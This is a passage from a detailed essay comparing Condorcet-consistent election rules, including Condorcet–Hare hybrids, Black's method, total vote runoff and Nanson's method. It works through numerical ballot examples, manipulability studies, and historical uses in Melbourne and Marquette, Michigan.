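With these results, counting wins does produce exactly two finalists, and W would beat X in the final. Without Y, however, W, X and Z would form a cycle and tie with one win each. Y's candidacy gives W and X an extra win apiece and keeps Z out of the final, even though every voter ranks Y below X. This is the kind of interference from a weak candidate that Maskin and Sen want to avoid.

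Choosing the candidates with the most wins doesn't reliably select two people either. In a three-way cycle it selects all three. With five candidates it can select one person who loses only once, or all five if each wins two contests.

Ties aside, the other two sets never have exactly two members. The first section showed this for the top cycle. For the uncovered set, suppose a member loses to somebody, and take the group of all candidates who beat that member. At least one candidate in the group is not covered by anyone else in it. Nobody outside the group covers that candidate either, because anyone who did would also beat the original member and so belong to the group. That candidate is therefore in the uncovered set, so every member who loses to somebody loses to another member. In a set of two, only one can lose to the other, so the other would have to beat everyone and be the Condorcet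 winner.

These sets are more useful for screening candidates than for choosing finalists. Suppose the 2016 rule admitted only the top cycle to the final and counted aggregate support only in contests between its members. In the six-candidate election, D, E and F would drop out. The summed margins among A, B and C are 6 for A, −2 for B and −4 for C, so A and B would be the finalists. A would win by 56 to 44, whereas D won without the screening. If contests outside the top cycle also counted, lopsided victories over D, E or F could still affect which two members reached the final.

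Screening by the top cycle removes nobody in the four-candidate pattern, so Y still affects the count. It also makes no difference when the only candidates are three in a cycle.

### Distance from being a Condorcet winner

Another approach is to choose the candidate who comes closest to being a Condorcet winner. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed one such rule in 1876. It elects the candidate who would beat everyone after the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on voters' ballots. *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* (Elkind and Slinko 2016), another chapter of the handbook, surveys many such measures. It describes a voting rule by the kind of agreement the rule is based on, such as the existence of a Condorcet winner, and by how the rule measures the ballots' distance from that agreement.

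On the 100 ballots, five measures give the following distances.

| Smallest change that makes the candidate a Condorcet winner | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add voters | 9 | 11 | 31 |
| Remove voters | 9 | 11 | 31 |
| Replace ballots | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Swap neighbouring names on ballots | 5 | 6 | 16 |
| Reverse pairwise results | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, A's only defeat is by 8 votes. Each new voter who ranks A first reduces the deficit by one, so A needs nine new voters to beat everyone. In general, a candidate needs one more new voter than the margin of their worst defeat. The candidate who needs the fewest is therefore the one whose worst defeat is smallest, who is also the winner under the smallest-loss rule. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* credits this observation to H. Peyton Young's article *Extending Condorcet's Rule* (1977).

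The last row leads to a different rule. To beat everyone, a candidate needs every pairwise loss reversed. *Distance rationalization of anonymous and homogeneous voting rules* (2016) gives the number of reversals as the number of candidates, minus one, minus the candidate's wins. The closest candidate is therefore the one with the most pairwise wins, a result usually credited to Christian Klamler (2005). In a three-way cycle, every candidate needs one reversal, as the symmetry argument requires.

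The measures in between lead to further rules. Removing voters gives Young's rule, which can require more information than the margins because the effect of removing a voter depends on that voter's whole ranking. Meskanen and Nurmi claimed in 2008 that replacing ballots also leads to Young's rule. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko disproved this in *On Distance Rationalizability of Some Voting Rules* with a set of ballots on which the two rules elect different people. Replacing ballots gives a rule that nobody had described before, and its winner is hard to compute.

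With four or more candidates, the one who needs the fewest new voters to beat everyone can differ from the one who needs the fewest results reversed. In an example by Wesley Holliday, one candidate has a single defeat, by 6 votes, and another has two, by 4 and by 2. The first needs one reversal or seven new voters, while the second needs two reversals or five new voters. Holliday bases his own rule on a condition that both measures satisfy (a later section covers it).

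Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, argues for counting votes rather than results. Suppose one candidate would become the Condorcet winner if a single ballot changed, while every rival would need a million changed ballots. A rule that could still elect a rival, however large that number became, would leave out something important. The most-wins rule can elect a rival in such a case because it treats a one-vote defeat the same as a landslide. A supporter of counting results could reply that two narrow defeats still mean two majorities preferred someone else.

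In the top four rows of the table, A is closest and B is second, and A would win a runoff between them. This seems to define the two top candidates without an outside standard, but with different margins the runoff can reject the closest candidate. Suppose the cycle ran in the same direction, but A beat B by 30, B beat C by 10 and C beat A by 8. Measured by worst defeat, A would be closest and C second, but C would win the runoff. There is no reason to trust the measure to pick the finalists but not the winner.

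"Closest to a Condorcet winner" is also a much looser description than it sounds. Elkind and Slinko present a theorem that any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one, and nobody else, also elects the closest candidate under some measure of distance. The proof builds the measure from the rule. From an election with no Condorcet winner, the distance is 1 to any election whose Condorcet winner is someone the rule would choose in the first, and 2 to every other election. This measure satisfies the mathematical definition of a distance, but it only repeats the rule's choices without explaining them. So a supporter who defends a backup rule because it elects the closest candidate also has to show that the distance measures something voters should care about, such as how many people would have to change their minds.

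### Is the definition circular?

Defining "top" by aggregate support or first choices isn't literally circular, because officials can add up either one without knowing who the best candidate is. Holliday and Pacuit claim only that such definitions raise "some of the same difficulties", which is correct. In a three-way cycle, a definition of the top two also determines the winner, so people can dispute it on the same grounds.

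One reasonable test of a definition of the top two is whether it includes the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Picking the two candidates with the most first choices fails this test in the variant of the first section's 100 ballots where nine voters move B up to second place. B is then the Condorcet winner, but the finalists are still A and C. Picking the two most-approved candidates fails it in the Gold and Green example.

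When there are three candidates and every voter ranks them all, a runoff between the two with the highest aggregate support elects the Condorcet winner, if one exists, without a separate first step. One candidate's winning margin is another's losing margin, so the three candidates' summed margins add up to zero. A Condorcet winner has a positive sum. If both rivals had larger sums, the total would be positive, which is impossible, so the Condorcet winner always reaches the runoff and wins it.

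The guarantee fails with a fourth candidate. Suppose W beats X, Y and Z by 2 votes each, X beats Y by 2, and X and Y both beat Z by 40. The summed margins are 40 for X, 36 for Y and 6 for W. W is the Condorcet winner but comes third. Maskin and Sen would still elect W, because they apply the runoff only after checking for a Condorcet winner. But their measure of the top two can leave out the candidate who is best by their own standard.

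A measure that passes the test when there is a Condorcet winner may still choose badly when there isn't one. The best argument for combining aggregate support with a runoff is that a measure might reliably identify the weakest of three candidates but be worse than a majority vote at choosing between the other two. The 100 ballots give this distinction little support. B leads A by 9 votes of aggregate support and A leads C by 12, so the rule relies on a gap of 12 to eliminate C but considers a gap of 9 too small to elect B.

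The stronger defence of A is that every candidate loses to another, and A's loss to C is the narrowest. Electing A overrides a margin of 8, while electing B overrides 10 and electing C overrides 30. But this argument supports the smallest-loss rule, which elects A without using aggregate support or a runoff.

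## Rules based on first choices: instant runoff as the backup

Instant runoff sometimes fails to elect a Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska, but it always produces a result, so it can serve as a backup. The combined rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise runs an instant runoff. Theorists call it Condorcet–Hare, after Thomas Hare, who in the nineteenth century devised the transfer of votes from eliminated candidates. The main argument for it is that voters can rarely gain by misreporting their rankings.

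### Condorcet–Hare and its variants

On the 100 ballots, no candidate beats both rivals, so the instant runoff decides. It drops B, who has the fewest first choices (19), and C then beats A by 54 to 46.

With five or more candidates, this simple version can elect someone outside the top cycle. Suppose 40 voters rank D first and E last, 40 rank E first and D last, and 20 rank A, B and C above both. Suppose also that A, B and C form a cycle. Each of them beats D and E by 60 to 40, but the three have only 20 first choices between them, so instant runoff eliminates them all and elects D or E.

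In 2011 the economist James Green-Armytage, in *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, compared four rules that avoid this problem:

- Woodall's method runs the instant runoff on all the candidates and elects the member of the top cycle who survives longest.
- Benham's method drops the candidate with the fewest first choices, checks whether anyone now beats everyone left, and repeats until someone does.
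- Smith–IRV removes everyone outside the top cycle and then runs an instant runoff.
- Tideman's alternative method removes everyone outside the top cycle, drops the candidate with the fewest first choices, works out the top cycle again among those left, and repeats.

With three candidates, these methods always agree with Condorcet–Hare, so they all elect C on the 100 ballots.

The bottom-two runoff repeatedly takes the two candidates with the fewest first choices and drops the one who loses to the other head to head. Maskin suggested this rule in 2021, and Electowiki's *Bottom-Two-Runoff IRV* traces it to a 2002 proposal by Rob LeGrand. On the 100 ballots, B and C have the fewest first choices. B beats C by 65 to 35, so C drops out. Of C's ballots, 26 move to B and nine to A, and A beats B by 55 to 45.

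Both rules start from the same first choices, 46, 35 and 19, but they elect different people. Instant runoff drops B, who has the fewest, while the bottom-two runoff keeps B if B beats C. In a three-way cycle, the bottom-two runoff always elects the candidate with the most first choices. That leader beats one rival and loses to the other, and because of the cycle, the rival the leader beats wins the bottom contest. With three candidates, the rule therefore amounts to using plurality as the backup, which Maskin had suggested to the Canadian committee in 2016. Instant runoff elects the leader of a three-way cycle only if the candidate in last place is the one who would have beaten the leader. On the 100 ballots, that candidate is C, who is second, so instant runoff elects C.

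With four candidates, the other variants can disagree too. Green-Armytage gives two examples with 15 voters each. In the first, six voters rank D > A > B > C, five rank B > C > A > D, and four rank C > A > B > D. In the second, four rank A > B > C > D, five rank B > D > A > C, and six rank C > D > A > B.

| Rule | 100 ballots | First 15-voter example | Second 15-voter example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet–Hare | C | B | B |
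| Woodall | C | B | B |
| Benham | C | B | A |
| Smith–IRV | C | A | B |
| Tideman's alternative | C | A | A |
| Bottom-two runoff | A | B | B |

In the first example, D loses to every other candidate, but six voters rank D first, which leaves A with no first choices. Smith–IRV and Tideman's method remove D at the start, so those six votes go to A, who wins. The other rules eliminate A first, but they would have elected A if D had not run. A candidate outside the top cycle can therefore still change the result under Woodall's and Benham's methods.

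The immunity of Smith–IRV and Tideman's method has a drawback, because extra ballots that name only the winner can make that winner lose. Suppose eight voters rank A, C, B, D; three rank B, A, C, D; seven rank C, B, D, A; and five rank D, B, A, C. Both methods elect A. If two more voters arrive and name only A, then A beats D pairwise, which pushes D out of the top cycle. D's five ballots then move to B before the count begins, and B wins. This can't happen under Woodall's or Benham's method.

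### How often voters can gain from a false ballot

In most studies of strategic voting, an election counts as manipulable if a group of voters who all prefer some other candidate to the winner under honest voting could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman applied this test to 54 rules. Their largest source was the Politbarometer, a regular German survey in which people rate politicians. From 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, they built 126,637 three-candidate elections, one for every trio of politicians in each survey. They also recorded how often each rule elected the candidate with the highest total rating, assuming honest votes.

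| Rule | Elections that no group could manipulate | Elections won by the highest-rated candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet–Hare | 98.04% | 95.16% |
| Instant runoff | 98.04% | 94.45% |
| Smallest-loss rule | 84.61% | 95.19% |
| Total vote runoff | 84.41% | 95.17% |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise plurality | 80.03% | 95.15% |
| Plurality | 77.49% | 90.27% |
| Black's method | 76.92% | 95.24% |
| Borda count | 62.26% | 95.42% |

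With three candidates and complete rankings, Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff always agrees with total vote runoff, so the two have the same score. The bottom-two runoff corresponds to the plurality backup, which scores 80.03%. Condorcet–Hare scores far higher than both, with almost no loss in the quality of the winner.

Survey ratings have the advantage that respondents had no reason to lie. Instant runoff and Condorcet–Hare also performed best in American election surveys, in a model that places voters and candidates in an eight-dimensional space of issues, and in a model that treats every division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely.

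Green-Armytage and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain the tie between those two rules. Adding a Condorcet step to instant runoff, or to most other rules, never creates a new opportunity for manipulation. Suppose A wins the instant runoff and no group can do better by changing its ballots. A majority can always elect whomever it wants by ranking that person first, so no majority prefers anyone to A. No rival is therefore a Condorcet winner, and A also wins under Condorcet–Hare. The voters who prefer some rival B to A already rank B above A and are not a majority, so they cannot make B a Condorcet winner. By assumption, they cannot make B win the instant runoff either.

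Condorcet–Hare also gives losing candidates a reason to quit the race less often than instant runoff does, an advantage this test does not measure. In Green-Armytage's 2011 simulations with five candidates, a losing candidate could get a result they liked better by quitting in 6.0% of instant runoff elections, but in only 0.7% of elections under the four hybrids.

Manipulation becomes easier under every rule as the number of candidates grows, but Benham's and Tideman's methods still resist it better than the smallest-loss rule. The same simulations placed 99 voters in a two-dimensional space and counted only groups whose members all cast the same false ballot, which slightly understates the problem. With four candidates, such groups could succeed in 10.4% of elections under Benham's method, 10.7% under Tideman's and 35.8% under the smallest-loss rule. With six candidates, the figures were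 26.2%, 27.9% and 59.9%. *Coalitional Manipulation of Voting Rules* (2021), which used real ballots and film ratings, also found little or no difference among the rules based on instant runoff.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) explains the ranking of the rules with a simple model. Each voter adopts one common ranking with some fixed probability and otherwise picks a ranking at random. In a large electorate, the smallest-loss rule is almost always manipulable if that probability is below one in seven, and almost never if it is above. The threshold for Black's method is one in four. For instant runoff it is zero, so any shared leaning, however slight, makes the rule almost never manipulable, and the proof above extends this result to Condorcet–Hare. Durand then tested the model on Netflix film ratings and on 162 American ranked elections,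 and it predicted the order of most rules well. On the Netflix data, with three to 11 candidates, instant runoff was manipulable less than 12% of the time.

All these figures measure opportunities for strategic voting, assuming that a group knows everyone else's ballot and coordinates perfectly, which large electorates seldom do. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, suggest reading them as a measure of how often some voters would regret their votes after seeing the result. On that reading, a score of 98% still counts in a rule's favour, but it doesn't predict how much strategic voting would take place.

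### Why burying usually fails

Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one really places them, in order to help a candidate one likes better. Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, gives an example with 100 voters:

| Voters | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C |
| 20 | B, A, C |
| 20 | B, C, A |
| 15 | C, B, A |

B is the Condorcet winner, beating A 55 to 45 and C 85 to 15. Suppose the 45 supporters of A bury B by ranking the candidates A, C, B. C then beats B 60 to 40, A beats C 65 to 35, and B still beats A, so the ballots contain a cycle that is absent from the voters' real opinions. The smallest-loss rule elects A, because A's defeat by 10 is the narrowest.

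Under Condorcet–Hare the trick fails. The first choices are still 45 for A, 40 for B and 15 for C, because A's supporters never ranked B first. C drops out, and B beats A by 55 to 45.

The bottom-two runoff does not give the same protection. It compares B with C, and the ballots that bury B make C win, so B is eliminated and A wins the election. Burying doesn't change first choices, but it does change pairwise results, which the bottom-two runoff uses to decide whom to eliminate. The documentation of CIVS, an online voting service, recommends both Condorcet–Hare and the bottom-two runoff to people who worry about burying, but for three candidates, at least, only the recommendation of Condorcet–Hare is sound.

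*Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) describes a condition that guarantees a candidate's safety from such manipulation. A "Super Condorcet Winner" has an above-average share of first choices in every subset of candidates that includes it, meaning more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. Suppose a group of voters who all rank A above such a candidate, B, tries to make A win instead. B would have to be eliminated while A is still in the race. The group's sincere ballots don't count toward B while A remains, so changing them can't lower B's total. B's total therefore stays above average, and B can't be in last place. In the example, B has 40% of first choices among the three candidates, more than the required third.

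A Condorcet winner with few first choices lacks this protection. In another of Green-Armytage's examples, 45 voters rank A, B, C; 10 rank B, A, C; 10 rank B, C, A; and 35 rank C, B, A. B again beats both rivals but has only 20 first choices. If A's 45 supporters bury B under C, they create a cycle, the instant runoff eliminates B, and A beats C by 55 to 45. Begich had the fewest first choices in Alaska in 2022, and a later section covers how voters could have exploited that.

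This squeeze on a central candidate is most common when opinion lies along a single line, and Condorcet–Hare loses its lead in those elections. The figures below show the share of elections that nobody could manipulate in the 2023 paper's simulations with three candidates and 999 voters.

| Dimensions of opinion | Condorcet–Hare | Smallest-loss rule | Condorcet winner, otherwise plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
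| 1 | 81.5% | 84.0% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 93.6% | 80.4% | 77.5% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Green-Armytage and colleagues consider the one-dimensional model unrealistic for elections to public office because it implies that only two candidates are ever anyone's last choice, which isn't true of real ballots. Still, a polarised electorate with one moderate candidate comes fairly close to the model, and there the case for Condorcet–Hare would be weaker than the headline figure of 98% suggests.

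The rule also offers little protection against strategic voting when the honest rankings already form a cycle. C wins on the 100 honest ballots, and all 46 of A's supporters rank C last. If only six of them put B first, B beats A by 51 to 49 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The smallest-loss rule elects A on the honest ballots, and 12 of B's 19 supporters would have to put C first for C to win instead.

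### Losing by gaining votes

Under instant runoff, a candidate can lose by gaining first-choice votes, and every hybrid built on it has the same defect. In Green-Armytage's 2011 example, seven voters rank A, B, C; eight rank B, C, A; six rank C, A, B; and two rank C, B, A. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A has seven first choices and B and C have eight each, so A drops out and B wins. If the two voters who rank C, B, A move B to the top, C falls to six first choices and drops out instead of A. C's ballots then go to A, who beats B by 13 to 10.

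Extra voters can do similar damage. Suppose four voters rank A, B, C; five rank B, C, A; and six rank C, A, B. A has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, and B wins. If two more voters rank A, B, C, then B is eliminated instead and C wins. The two new voters ranked C last, so they would have got a better result by not voting.

Defenders of Condorcet–Hare reply that these failures happen only when there is a cycle, which can be proved for the first kind. A Condorcet winner who moves up on some ballots still beats everyone, so a candidate can lose by rising only if they had won through the backup. Under plain instant runoff, this can happen even without a cycle. Using Alaska's 2022 ballots, Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) calculate in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* that Peltola could have lost to Begich by gaining 5,164 first choices from Palin. This works if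 those voters had ranked only Palin. Condorcet–Hare would have elected Begich with or without the shift.

The bottom-two runoff does better on this count. With three candidates, the leader in first choices wins any cycle, and a leader who moves up on some ballots is still the leader, so gaining support can't make the winner lose. However, this variant resists burying poorly.

### What the count leaves out

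On these 100 ballots, the instant runoff result depends only on the first choices and the contest between A and C. B is eliminated first, although 72 voters rank B second, and C then beats A. A's 46 supporters all rank B second and C last, but their lower choices are never counted because A is never eliminated.

Dodgson raised a version of this complaint in 1876, with an example in which dropping the candidate with the fewest first choices failed to elect the one who needed the fewest changes to beat everyone. The same happens with the 100 ballots, where C wins but needs by far the most swaps of neighbouring names to beat everyone.

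Because Condorcet–Hare uses first choices, adding ballots that cancel out can also change the winner. If 17 more voters rank B, C, A and another 17 rank the reverse, A, C, B, every margin stays the same. But the first choices are now 63 for A, 36 for B and 35 for C, so C drops out and A wins. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, a rule that depends only on margins always ignores such a pair of opposite ballots. Such a rule also gives a voter's preference between two adjacent candidates the same weight anywhere in the ranking, whereas Condorcet–Hare treats the top as special.

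Hyman and colleagues defend that special treatment by arguing that instant runoff also holds contests between pairs of candidates, but counts only the voters who do not prefer some other serious contender. On the 100 ballots, C beats B by 35 to 19 under this count, because A's supporters are left out. They compare this to a party primary, in which members choose their candidate without help from the other side. In their view, Peltola's voters should not get to decide which Republican is stronger.

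Some people will find that attractive, but it's an awkward argument for a backup rule. Electing the Condorcet winner already means counting every voter's preference between every pair of candidates. In Alaska that means letting Peltola's supporters choose Begich over Palin. If their opinion should count when it produces a Condorcet winner, it is hard to see why it should stop counting when there is a cycle. The better defence of first choices is practical, since voters can't change them by burying a rival.

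The reply about cycles is also weaker for a squeezed candidate than for one who loses by gaining votes. With honest ballots, Condorcet–Hare elects a broadly acceptable candidate who beats everyone, however few first choices that person has. But voters can create a cycle by ranking dishonestly. In the example where B has only 20 first choices, the honest rankings contain no cycle, and A's supporters create one so that the backup will remove B. A rule that drops candidates for having few first choices gives voters a reason to bury a compromise candidate, even when honest ballots would produce no cycle.

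## Rules based on aggregate support: Black's method and total vote runoff

Condorcet–Hare ignores many of voters' lower choices. Two other backup rules, Black's method and total vote runoff, use every preference on every ballot because they rely on aggregate support. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, the candidate with the most aggregate support. Total vote runoff eliminates the candidate with the least aggregate support, recalculates the totals without that candidate, and repeats until one is left.

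### Electing the highest or dropping the lowest

Duncan Black, who proved the theorem about single-peaked preferences, proposed his method in a 1958 book on committees and elections. On the 100 ballots, B has the most aggregate support and C the least, so Black's method elects B. Total vote runoff drops C and elects A, who beats B by 55 to 45.

Foley and Maskin get the same kind of split from a cycle in which 35% of voters rank x, y, z; 34% rank y, z, x; and 31% rank z, x, y. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, y has 203 points, x has 201 and z has 196. Black's method elects y. Total vote runoff eliminates z and then elects x, who beats y by 66 to 34. It seems odd for a lead of two points out of 600 to outweigh such a large majority, but a supporter of Black's method can reply that x loses to z by 65 to 35, almost as heavily as y loses to x.

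The two rules can also agree. In one of Foley's examples, 30% rank A, B, C; 25% rank C, A, B; and 45% rank B, C, A. B has 120 votes of aggregate support, C has 95 and A has 85. A is the only candidate who beats B, and total vote runoff eliminates A first, so B wins under both rules. In a three-way cycle, the rules agree only when the candidate who beats the leader in aggregate support has the least support.

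With three candidates, total vote runoff gives the same result as Maskin and Sen's 2016 runoff whenever both use the same ballots, because dropping the lowest candidate leaves the highest two.

### Nanson, Baldwin and a city in Michigan

Edward Nanson, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, described a rule of this kind in *Methods of election*, a paper he presented on 12 October 1882. His method runs a Borda count, excludes everyone whose score is no higher than the average, and repeats the count with those who remain. He expected each round to remove about half the field, so eight candidates would need about three rounds. In a chapter called *A Modification of Proposed Method*, he noted that the Trinity College Dialectic Society already used a version that excluded only the lowest candidate each time, which is now called total vote runoff.

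Nanson preferred his own version partly because, in a three-way cycle, it always elects the candidate with the narrowest defeat. That candidate wins by more than they lose, so their score is above average. The rival who beats them has the smallest winning margin of the three and a larger defeat, so that rival's score is below average and they are eliminated in the first round. The only opponent who can remain is the one that the candidate with the narrowest defeat beats.

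Total vote runoff doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the cycle runs in the same direction as in the 100 ballots, but A beats B by 12, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 30. The summed margins are −18 for A, −2 for B and 20 for C. Nanson's method excludes A and B together and elects C. Total vote runoff drops only A, and B then beats C, even though C has both the most aggregate support and the narrowest defeat. On the 100 ballots, both methods elect A.

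The drop-the-lowest version is now named after J. M. Baldwin, who helped to write it into the University of Melbourne's election rules. The university liked Nanson's method but feared the work of counting. *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (Baldwin 1926) describes an easier count, in which scrutineers fill in one table with a column and a row for each candidate. Each cell shows how many voters prefer the column's candidate to the row's, so the sum of a column is that candidate's aggregate support. To exclude a candidate, the scrutineers cover that candidate's column and row with strips of paper and add up the remaining cells in each column. Nobody has to look at the ballots again, so dropping one candidate at a time takes only a few extra minutes.

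The university used the method in December 1925 for two elections, one with 1,550 ballots and six candidates and the other with 688 ballots and nine. About 12 scrutineers took about 13 hours, a third of which they spent opening envelopes and checking voters' names.

The only well-documented use in public elections was in Marquette, Michigan, which had Nanson's method from 1918 to 1933. The city gave one point for a first choice, two for a second and three for a third, so low totals were good, and officials eliminated candidates above the average. According to Gruber (2025), in *Nanson's voting method*, only three elections in those years had more than two candidates:

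- In 1920, an unfamiliar ballot form confused voters, and officials threw out at least 100 ballots.
- In 1928, Ralph Eldredge won a seat on the city commission amid rumours that his supporters and William Janzen's had traded second choices to defeat Simon Anderson. Nobody proved it.
- In 1932, Anderson won and announced that he would move to repeal the system, which the city did in February 1933.

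Such a trade would have left Anderson with the third choices of both groups. Critics also found the system hard to understand and costly to run. In all three elections the winner also had the most first choices, so plurality rule would have elected the same people from the same ballots. Wakefield, Michigan, adopted the system but never used it, because of doubts about whether it was constitutional, according to a passage from Hoag and Hallett's 1926 book *Proportional Representation* that Markus Schulze quotes on a mailing list about election methods.

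### Why a Condorcet winner always survives

Total vote runoff doesn't need a separate check for a Condorcet winner, because it never drops one. Suppose there are V voters and n candidates, and every voter ranks everyone. Each candidate is in n − 1 pairwise contests, and the two candidates in a contest share V votes, so the average aggregate support is V(n − 1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than V/2 votes in each contest, so its support is above average. The candidate with the least support can't be above average, so the Condorcet winner stays. Dropping someone else doesn't change the remaining contests, so the same argument applies in every round, and the Condorcet winner wins the last round.

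It follows that the winner always comes from the top cycle. If only one member of the top cycle remained, it would beat everyone else still in the race, so total vote runoff couldn't eliminate it. Nanson's method can eliminate several members at once, so it needs a further argument, which Nanson gives in *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. The members of the top cycle win all their contests with outsiders, and their contests with each other cancel out. Their average score is therefore above the overall average, so they can't all be eliminated in the same round.

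In the six-candidate election, total vote runoff elects A, whereas the 2016 runoff elected D. The table gives the summed margins in each round of total vote runoff.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 36 | 32 | −86 | F |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −8 | | E |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | −2 | −6 | | | D |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | −4 | | | | C |
| 5 | 12 | −12 | | | | | B |

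Black's method uses only the first row and elects D, who loses to A, B and C. This can happen with just five candidates. If E had not run, D would still lead A by 34 to 10, although the 2016 runoff would then elect A. It can't happen with four, because a top cycle of three leaves only one outsider, who loses every contest. A simple fix is to apply Black's method only to the top cycle, which would elect A here.

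Under total vote runoff, unlike Black's method, a winner can lose by gaining support. A wins on the 100 ballots. Suppose 22 of the 26 voters who rank C, B, A change to C, A, B. A rises to 123 votes of aggregate support, B falls to 88 and C stays at 89. The rule now eliminates B instead of C, and C beats A by 54 to 46. Under Black's method, a winner who moves up on some ballots gains votes while no rival does, so the winner still wins. The choice between the two rules is therefore between a guarantee that the winner comes from the top cycle and a guarantee that extra support never hurts the winner, at least without the repair.

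### Candidates a voter leaves off

The proof above assumes that every pairwise contest divides the same number of votes. Real voters often rank only one or two candidates, so the rule must also cover the candidates they leave unranked. Foley (2023), in *Total Vote Runoff*, treats these candidates as tied for the remaining places and divides the votes for those places equally. With three candidates, a ballot that names only A gives A two votes and the others half a vote each. With four, it gives A three votes and the others one each. This amounts to giving both candidates half a vote in any contest where the voter expresses no preference, as Baldwin's rule also does.

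In a post on the Election Law Blog, Foley calls this detail necessary for the Condorcet guarantee. The following 100 ballots show why.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 26 | X only |
| 10 | X, W |
| 26 | Y only |
| 10 | Y, W |
| 15 | W, X |
| 13 | W, Y |

W is the Condorcet winner, beating X and Y by 38 to 36 each, with the remaining voters expressing no preference. X beats Y by 51 to 49. If unranked candidates get nothing, the totals are 87 for X, 85 for Y and 76 for W, so W is eliminated and X wins. If voters with no preference between two candidates instead give each of them half a vote, the totals are 102 for W, 100 for X and 98 for Y, so Y is eliminated and W beats X.

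The problem is that only 74 votes are counted in each of W's contests, while 100 are counted in the contest between X and Y. Adding up each candidate's margins instead of votes gives the same order as using half votes, with totals of 4 for W, 0 for X and −4 for Y, and this rule could be written into law more simply.

Nanson had worked through the same problem in *Incomplete Voting Papers*. He imagined equal numbers of voters ranking A, B and B, A, with the rest naming only C. If a ballot naming only C gives C one vote, C can lose despite having a majority of first choices. With 22 voters for A, B, 22 for B, A and 56 for C alone, A and B get 66 votes each and C gets 56. If the ballot gives C two votes and the others nothing, C can win although most voters put C last. With 28, 28 and 44 voters, C gets 88 votes and A and B get 84 each. Nanson proposed giving C one and a half votes. This is equivalent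 to Foley's two votes for C and half a vote for each of the others, because subtracting half a vote from every candidate leaves the differences unchanged.

For practical use, however, Nanson recommended a simpler scale that gives one vote to the last name marked, two to the one above it, and so on. He knew that this could produce the first error, but thought the penalty would encourage voters to rank more candidates. The simpler scale is a poor choice for a modern election, because a computer can handle half votes and many people will name only one candidate whatever the rule is. Marquette used the fair version. If a voter marked only one name, that candidate got 1 point and each of the others got 2½.

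### A small change to instant runoff

Maskin and Foley (2022) brought total vote runoff back into public debate shortly before the American midterm elections of 2022, when they proposed it in The Washington Post in *Alaska's ranked-choice voting is flawed. But there's an easy fix*. Foley's 2023 law review article, which credits the idea to his correspondence with Maskin, gives the fuller case. Places such as Alaska already use ranked ballots and eliminate one candidate at a time. Foley would keep both practices but eliminate the candidate with the fewest total votes instead of the one with the fewest first choices. He avoids the term "Borda score" because he thinks it would put voters off.

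Foley's main example is an imaginary Senate race in Ohio where 35% of voters rank Vance, Portman, Ryan; 18% rank Portman, Vance, Ryan; 7% rank Portman, Ryan, Vance; and 40% rank Ryan, Portman, Vance. Portman beats Ryan by 60 to 40 and Vance by 65 to 35, but has the fewest first choices, so instant runoff drops him and elects Vance. The total votes are 125 for Portman, 88 for Vance and 87 for Ryan, so total vote runoff drops Ryan and elects Portman. From Alaska's 2022 ballots, Foley calculates about 211,000 total votes for Begich, 187,000 for Peltola and 167,000 for Palin, so total vote runoff would have dropped Palin and elected Begich.

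Like instant runoff, Foley's version stops as soon as more than half the voters rank one candidate first. He says this makes it operate differently from Baldwin's method, but stopping early can't change the winner, because a candidate with a majority of first choices beats every remaining candidate.

These examples all have a Condorcet winner, so Black's method would give the same results. In *Tournament Elections with Round-Robin Primaries* (2021), Foley had proposed electing the candidate with the most pairwise wins and breaking ties by total votes. In a three-way cycle this is Black's method. The 2023 article acknowledges that such a count is the more direct way to find the candidate whom majorities prefer, but chooses total vote runoff because it looks more like the system Alaska already has. That is a sensible reason for a reformer, but it has nothing to do with who deserves to win a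 cycle, and choosing total vote runoff changes the winner on the 100 ballots from B to A.

The change is also larger for voters than for election offices. Instant runoff counts a second choice only after the first choice is eliminated. Total vote runoff counts it immediately, so it can help defeat the voter's favourite. Foley considers whether an extreme candidate could exploit this by telling supporters to rank nobody else. In his example, 39% of voters rank only a Trump-backed Republican; 21% rank a traditional Republican first, the Trump-backed one second and a Democrat last; and 40% rank the Democrat first, the traditional Republican second and the Trump-backed one last. The total votes are 99 for the Trump-backed candidate, 99.5 for the Democrat and 101.5 for the traditional Republican. The Trump-backed candidate is eliminated, and the Democrat wins by 40 to 21. If the 39% had ranked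 the traditional Republican second, that candidate would have won, so the tactic gives them a result they presumably like less.

Foley shows that the tactic can't elect the extreme candidate if that candidate has under 40% of first choices and all the Democrat's voters rank the traditional Republican second. If enough of the traditional Republican's voters rank the Democrat second, the tactic can fail even when the extreme candidate has 44% of first choices.

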